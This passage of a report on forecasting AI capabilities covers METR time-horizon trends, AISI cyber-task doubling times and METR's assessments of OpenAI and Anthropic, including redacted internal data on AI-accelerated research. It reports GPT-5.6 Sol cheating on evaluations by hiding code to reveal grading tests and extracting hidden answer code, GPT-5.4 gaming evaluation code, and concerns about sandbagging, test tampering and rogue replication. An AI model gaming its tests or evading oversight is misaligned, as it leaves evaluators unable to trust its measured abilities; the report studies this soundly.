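| 10^26 FLOP (forecast) | 8% | 43% | 78% |

If a company's threshold for stronger security is 50% on this test, the first column suggests that the next model will be far below it, while the last column suggests that the current model is already close and the next will be far above it.

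Real data show a similar trade-off between training and inference. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300, about a fourteenth as many. This comparison pools the best models from many families, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training compute. Extra tokens eventually stopped helping, so a small model can't always catch up by using more of them.

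Anyone who can set token limits through a company's API can measure much of this surface. To add reinforcement-learning compute as a third dimension, evaluators need checkpoints from that stage of training and the amount of compute used to produce each one, and companies usually keep both private.

### The number of runs

McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment covered 398 tasks and six models. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without, which comes to 23,880 runs.

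A smaller study of five family members, with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, needs 2,500 runs if one long run also provides the results for all the smaller budgets. Separate runs at four budgets would take 10,000. METR points out that using a single run works only if a model's behaviour doesn't depend on how much time it is told it has. A model told it has 1 million tokens may use a quicker approach than one told it has 50 million. Evaluators can check this by repeating a few tasks with separate limits. Testing three reinforcement-learning checkpoints of each family member, instead of only the finished model, would triple the total number of runs.

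On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 2,500 similar runs would cost about $25,000. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that each attempt at AISI's longer simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000. Five attempts by each of five models would therefore cost $75,000 to $125,000 if all five were as expensive to run as a leading model. An evaluator who can't afford that should usually cut the number of tasks before lowering the largest token limit, because a low limit first eliminates successes on the hardest tasks.

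## Forecasts from successive model releases

Outsiders seldom know how much compute went into a leading model, but they know when it was released. Many forecasters therefore plot the best result at each release date and extend the trend.

The models on such a chart are a family only in a loose sense, because compute, data and training methods all change from one release to the next. Forecasts based on release dates have still been useful over several months. When wrong, they have mostly been too low, because progress sped up, and the next change of pace can't be predicted from the dates alone.

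### Fitting a time horizon

A long-running trend needs a measure that models don't quickly max out. METR's answer is to measure models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

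S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, S is the model's chance of success, and b sets how quickly S falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, S is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

For example, METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% time horizon at about 30 minutes. These two values make b about 0.57 and determine the rest of the curve.

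| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
| 20 hours | 16% |

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than people. Success rates vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used to measure difficulty come from people who are new to the work, so they are closer to what a freelancer would need than to what an experienced employee would.

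### The doubling time and its revisions

METR plots the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. If the points lie on a straight line, the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

h(T) = h₀ × 2^(T/d)

h₀ is the horizon at the start, T is the time since then and d is the doubling time. In March 2025 METR estimated d at about seven months for the best models since 2019, and noted that a four-month doubling time might fit the latest models better.

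Later estimates were mostly closer to four months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and this change alone cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. After METR's next revision, in November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

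| Date of estimate | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| August 2025 | 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The choice of doubling time matters a lot even over one year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the larger set of tasks. Twelve months of growth would take that to about 17 hours at the March 2025 rate and about 37 hours at the January 2026 rate.

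### A safety forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR has used the trend to judge how dangerous a company's next models could be. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it concluded that further development was unlikely to be dangerous as long as the next improvement was no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. That condition was somewhat circular, since the size of the next improvement was what METR needed to forecast. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead asked what OpenAI might be able to build within six months.

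METR was concerned about AI systems gaining the ability to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to carry out "rogue replication", in which a system obtains and keeps the resources to run independently of people. A company could have a model with either ability before releasing it, so testing finished products would be too late.

METR gave the model 170 tasks and up to 32 million tokens for each attempt. It estimated the horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected growth as follows:

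1. It randomly resampled its data many times, a technique called bootstrapping. Each resample gave a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models and a slightly different horizon for the new one.
2. In each resample, it extended the growth from the new model's horizon. It dated that horizon 60 days before the release, because OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally by then.
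3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a value that only one in forty exceeded.

The result was an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other reasonable ways of extending the trend would give less than 20 hours.

The bound allows for about seven months of growth, five until April and two from the 60-day shift. Over seven months, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes grows to 5 hours 24 minutes if it doubles every seven months, and to about 9 hours if it doubles every four. Without the shift, the figures would be about 4 hours 25 minutes and 6 hours 25 minutes. The rest of the bound comes from allowing for a higher starting point and faster growth than the central estimates.

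With a horizon below 20 hours, OpenAI's models would still fail more than half the time at projects that take an expert longer, such as rebuilding a Flash video game just by playing it. METR judged this level of capability too low for either danger, partly because models tend to do worse in real settings than on its tests. It also warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could make the forecast wrong.

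### What OpenAI told METR

METR could not see the model's training compute, so it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the assumptions behind its assessment.

| What METR needed to assume | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Training had not made the test results misleading | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model had not become much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The measured abilities fitted the trend expected from the growth in effective training compute |
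| OpenAI had no evidence against METR's results | It knew of none, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model could not easily sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, and people oversaw its security-critical work |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

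The answer about effective compute is the most relevant to forecasting. If performance follows effective compute and OpenAI knows how much it used, OpenAI can tell whether a model is on trend much better than anyone who has only release dates. But METR received only a summary of that comparison, with no published curve to check. METR assumed all the answers were true and did not independently verify any of them.

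The schedule left little time for checking in any case. METR first received access on 4 November and had OpenAI's most important answers by 10 November. Two days later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing, so METR had to collect most of its results again. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

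### How the forecast turned out

By April 2026 METR had measured three newer OpenAI models, all of them well below the bound.

| Model | Company | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | at least 16 hours |

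The comparison with the bound is inexact because these figures come from the larger set of tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 3 hours 57 minutes on that set, and raising the bound proportionally would put it at almost 20 hours. OpenAI's measured models were therefore further below the bound than they seem.

That is only modest evidence for the method, since a bound of 100 hours would have held too. METR also designed the bound to cover models that OpenAI had not released, and outsiders can't check those. When METR last updated its list in May, it had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, the next OpenAI model.

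METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a horizon of at least 16 hours, above the forecast's 13 hours 25 minutes. The forecast covered only OpenAI and used growth rates from OpenAI's models, so this result doesn't refute it. But anyone who treated the forecast as a limit for the whole industry would have been wrong within four months.

An industry-wide forecast from the same period was too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her central estimate to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours. By March she considered the forecast much too conservative. In November, according to Faisal,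 models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. METR had changed its tasks again by then, so the comparison is approximate, but the faster doubling time would clearly have given a better forecast than the long-run one.

### The UK trend for cyberattacks

AISI applies the same method to tasks that involve finding and exploiting security weaknesses. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% time horizons, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time.

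In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. These doubling times correspond to annual growth of 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed substantially above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and it did not present its fitted curve as a forecast.

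The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results. The security research firm Lyptus estimated that the doubling time for cyberattack tasks was 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The studies differ in tasks, token limits and success thresholds, but all found faster recent growth.

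AISI's results also show that a chart with one release date for each model can't show improvements between versions of the same model. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both simulated network attacks, including one that no model had completed before.

### Why the measure is wearing out

Long tasks are expensive to create and to time. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, its task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. AISI had only six tasks that long, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit.

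Locating the 50% point on a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the point lies beyond the longest task, and the data barely constrain how far. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks will help, but doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models was nearly constant across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going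 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This can't explain the fast growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already above two hours, but it makes the earlier part of the trend harder to interpret.

Cheating has become an even bigger problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

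METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but also removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust.

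The effect of this choice has grown quickly in OpenAI's models. The GPT-5.4 figures come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*.

| Model | Horizon if cheating is failure | Horizon if cheating is success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | over 23 |

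More cheating is part of the reason, but changing the results of a few long tasks also moves the 50% point much further as models approach the limit of the test.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. It relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably sensible, but it means METR used the trend to make up for a measurement that should have tested the trend.

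### The November 2026 update

METR next added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential for some capabilities, but that models were weaker on tasks requiring judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

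Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and these tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. A trend based on them may therefore overstate how quickly models are improving at other tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models' horizons on METR's measure already far exceed their horizons on real work. He compared estimates of METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how well models do real work inside the companies. For September 2026, he put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours by METR's measure, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

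Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the difference in ability. He derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than from direct tests. Some of the tasks that employees give to a model may also be impossible, and if more than a fifth are, no model can reach 80% success. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Even so, a ratio of more than 100 is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company could hand over to a model.

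### What the date hides

The main objection to these forecasts is that they use release date as a proxy for several causes of progress: spending on compute, better chips and better training methods. A change in any of them can break the trend.

OpenAI's perplexity figures from November 2026 suggest that this has happened. They cover 13 models, measured on a fixed collection of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have badly underestimated the improvement.

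People who accept the break disagree about its cause. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. If so, the fast fall in loss is partly a one-off catch-up. If better methods or help from AI caused the fall instead, the faster pace could last. Release dates can't distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI's compute figures for each model would help.

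Loss is also an incomplete guide, because reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing its pre-training. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, in 2026 OpenAI's loss broke its trend but two capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

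Combining data from several companies can hide further breaks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the Epoch Capabilities Index one company at a time. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025, a change that also appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Because each company led the field after its speed-up, a chart of the best models makes it look as though the whole industry accelerated. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year later. If so, forecasters should not expect a similar speed-up every year.

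### Why forecasters still use the trend

Supporters of the trend can reply that a forecaster who works from inputs has to predict spending, chips and methods separately, then estimate how each affects performance. An error in any of these steps will affect the forecast. Forecasting from release dates avoids these steps, and it did well in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest.

The doubling time is also much more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

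The reason is simple. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor k, the logarithm of each one changes by the same amount:

log(k × h) = log k + log h

The whole line moves up or down, and its slope stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

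The trend therefore gives a better estimate of how fast horizons are growing than of when a model will reach a particular horizon. If all horizons are overestimated by a factor of 2.3 and the doubling time is four months, models will reach any given horizon nearly five months later than forecast.

### If compute growth slows

How much a slowdown in spending would matter depends on how much of the progress comes from spending. As a simple model, suppose that time horizons depend only on effective compute:

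effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of training methods

In this invented example, spending triples each year, FLOP per dollar grows 1.4-fold, and methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows 12.6-fold a year, and the horizon doubles every four months. The relationship between effective compute and the horizon is the same in every row.

| Scenario | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time | A 40-hour horizon one year later |
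|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 12.6-fold | 4 months | 320 hours |
| Spending stops growing | 4.2-fold | 7.1 months | 130 hours |
| Spending stops growing and methods improve half as fast | 2.4-fold | 11.4 months | 83 hours |

The last row is plausible because researchers need compute to test new methods, and a shortage would probably slow their work too. A forecast from release dates would give 320 hours in every case until enough new models had come out to reveal the change.

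Limits on scaling reinforcement learning could slow progress even if total spending kept growing. A company that starts from DeepSeek's share for R1-Zero, 3.75% of pre-training compute, could increase reinforcement-learning compute tenfold and reach 37.5%. Another tenfold increase would take it to almost four times pre-training compute, unless pre-training grew as well. Once reinforcement learning makes up much of the budget, its compute can't grow much faster than the budget. METR's November 2026 results show no sign that this limit has slowed progress yet.

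Companies could also slow down on purpose. OpenAI proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that pre-training loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and to use the time to find better methods. Time horizons might then keep growing without further progress in pre-training, and a forecaster who had only release dates would not know that the source of progress had changed.

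## Assessments that used developers' internal data

METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's score on a capability index, Anthropic appeared to have made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. The company might have trained a much larger model than usual, or its research might have become faster. A forecaster would expect faster research to affect the next model too, while a single large training run might not be repeated so soon. Nobody outside the company could tell which explanation was right, because the model's training compute was not public and its score and release date fitted both.

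Later in 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. But Anthropic did not make public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check these conclusions.

### More compute or faster research

If effective compute normally grows 12.6-fold a year, the invented rate used earlier to illustrate a slowdown in spending, it grows about 3.5-fold in six months. Eight months of progress in two months is six months more than normal, so a training run 3.5 times larger than the trend implied would explain the whole jump, even if research were no faster than before. Methods 3.5 times more efficient than expected would also explain it, as would many combinations of the two.

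A larger run was plausible because Anthropic's growing revenue gave it more money for compute. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

Evidence for faster research was harder to interpret. One circulating claim was that Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, and calls that very unlikely. Anthropic attributed the jump to human work but gave no details.

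Public data are better at showing when progress sped up than why. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of them. The best fit for those three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. This result links the acceleration to a type of model, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new training method from the effect of the compute and staff that companies put into it.

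### Four companies in one pilot

In a pilot exercise from 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. They also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how the companies used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the danger of AI agents operating inside a company without its knowledge. METR assessed companies rather than particular releases, so it didn't have to wait for a product launch.

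METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of their information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started the exercise and left. This is a serious weakness for forecasting, because companies with alarming trends may have the strongest reason to leave.

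METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. That probably helped keep four competitors in the exercise, but comparing companies is one of the few ways to find out why some improve faster than others.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next assessment examined one company in more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

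*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's fuller list of what it saw: measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI sped up the work, and forecasts for a future model. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had to accept OpenAI's word that performance matched the growth in effective compute, whereas at Anthropic it could examine such figures itself.

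Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access", but Anthropic could refuse particular requests (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and had no access to them, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores for those models instead of producing its own.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those that a program or another model can grade) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

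### Anthropic's version of the capability index

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the original but different data. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores connect the internal and public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

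To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a trend in two straight pieces, one before a chosen date and one after it, and compares their slopes:

slope ratio = index points per year after the date / index points per year before it

For October 2025, METR's main estimate of the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR put this another way in a passage in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

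Anthropic's unreleased models helped to rule out a simpler explanation, that Mythos was a single jump after which progress returned to its old pace. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year, and a model released six months after the break is 5 points above the old line. A one-off jump of 5 points and a doubling of the slope fit that model equally well. After another six months, a new model would be 5 points above the old line if there had been a one-off jump, and 10 points above it if the slope had doubled. The unreleased models provided extra data points of this kind, placed on the same timeline as the public models by the day each became available to most employees. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz.

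The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The ratio is so sensitive because the data don't fix the size of an index point. Stretching or shrinking only the top of the scale changes the ratio, while adding the same number to every score or multiplying every score by the same number does not. Suppose the index rose by 10 points in the year before the break and 19 in the year after it, a ratio of 1.9. If a different assumption shrinks the later points to 0.6 of their size, the ratio falls to 1.1. If it stretches them to 1.5 times their size, the ratio rises to 2.9. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which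 leaves fewer tests to measure the newest models.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, which would make the recent change look too large. Alternatively, competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, so including OpenAI's models could also make the earlier trend steeper and the ratio smaller.

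The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already met it. But if the years before October 2025 were unusually slow for Anthropic, as METR thinks possible, a comparison with its fastest earlier period would give a lower ratio.

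### Compute, people and AI

METR saw figures for training compute and staff as well as scores, so it could test explanations that public data can't confirm or rule out. It was much more confident in some of its conclusions than in others.

| Possible cause | METR's conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute | Not the cause of the acceleration | Confident |
| Human work and other non-AI factors | Probably had a large influence in late 2025 | Moderate |
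| AI help with research | Most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80% | Substantially uncertain |

METR's conclusion about training compute answers much of the original question about Mythos. Rapid growth in Anthropic's training compute would explain an acceleration only if the growth rate had increased. But METR's conclusion applies to the whole trend, so an unusually large training run could still explain part of Mythos's jump.

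The estimate of AI's share of the speedup is a guess, and the size of the speedup is also uncertain. On a simple reading, if progress is twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and progress without it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. If progress is actually 1.3 times as fast, AI accounts for 0.24 of the extra 0.3. If it is 3 times as fast, AI accounts for 1.6 of the extra 2.0.

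Employees disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this estimate as very loose evidence.

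A gain of that size for individuals need not contradict a doubling of overall progress. Cotra estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Let c be the old contribution of compute and m the old contribution of methods. The required speed-up in methods, x, satisfies c + xm = 2(c + m), so x = 2 + c/m. It is 2.5 if methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, and 3 if they contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.
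2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour increases, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace therefore takes still more labour, and Cotra's rough estimate is a factor of about ten.

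Published figures on programming had already suggested a smaller gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

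Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses this model of progress in training methods:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

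If only labour increases, it must rise 3.5-fold to double progress. If labour and R&D compute both double, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that in that case, less than half of the acceleration would be due to AI.

Readers can't tell whether METR allowed for this, because Anthropic redacted its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic expanded its experiments because AI had made researchers more productive, AI was also indirectly responsible for the gains from those experiments. Counting R&D compute separately is still useful to forecasters, because a shortage or a regulation could limit it even while AI kept improving.

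### Redactions and what readers can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

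The reason is credible, since a competitor could learn from Anthropic's estimates of which methods save the most compute. But independent forecasters need the same estimates to separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing the estimates might not have settled every question.

Readers can still examine part of the argument. METR's chart of index scores includes unreleased models and shows that the faster trend doesn't depend on Mythos alone. Readers can compare the released models with Epoch AI's public index and can see how much the result changes under other assumptions. But they can't repeat the internal tests, inspect the training compute or follow the reasoning behind the 80%.

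The missing evidence matters most for forecasts. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the speed-up ended now, the next year would bring one year of progress at the old rate. If the current rate continued, the next year would bring about 1.9 years' worth, and if the rate increased by the same factor again, about 3.6. The public evidence makes an immediate return to the old rate seem less likely but gives little basis for choosing between the other two scenarios. METR published no forecasts of its own for future models.

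### Public and private versions of the risk reports

METR also reviewed the conclusions about the automation of research and development in Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports. These reviews give a rare chance to compare what a company tells the public with its internal information.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public position | Catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low | AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
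| Private information | Internal tests, monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey | A fuller report with a central estimate just below two, plus other internal data |
| METR's view | The conclusion was right, but the evidence was inadequate | Catastrophic risk was low, but the public report understated the acceleration |

The February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR criticised its use of the staff survey, which had a small sample and overly coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. The report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

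METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it did not review whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

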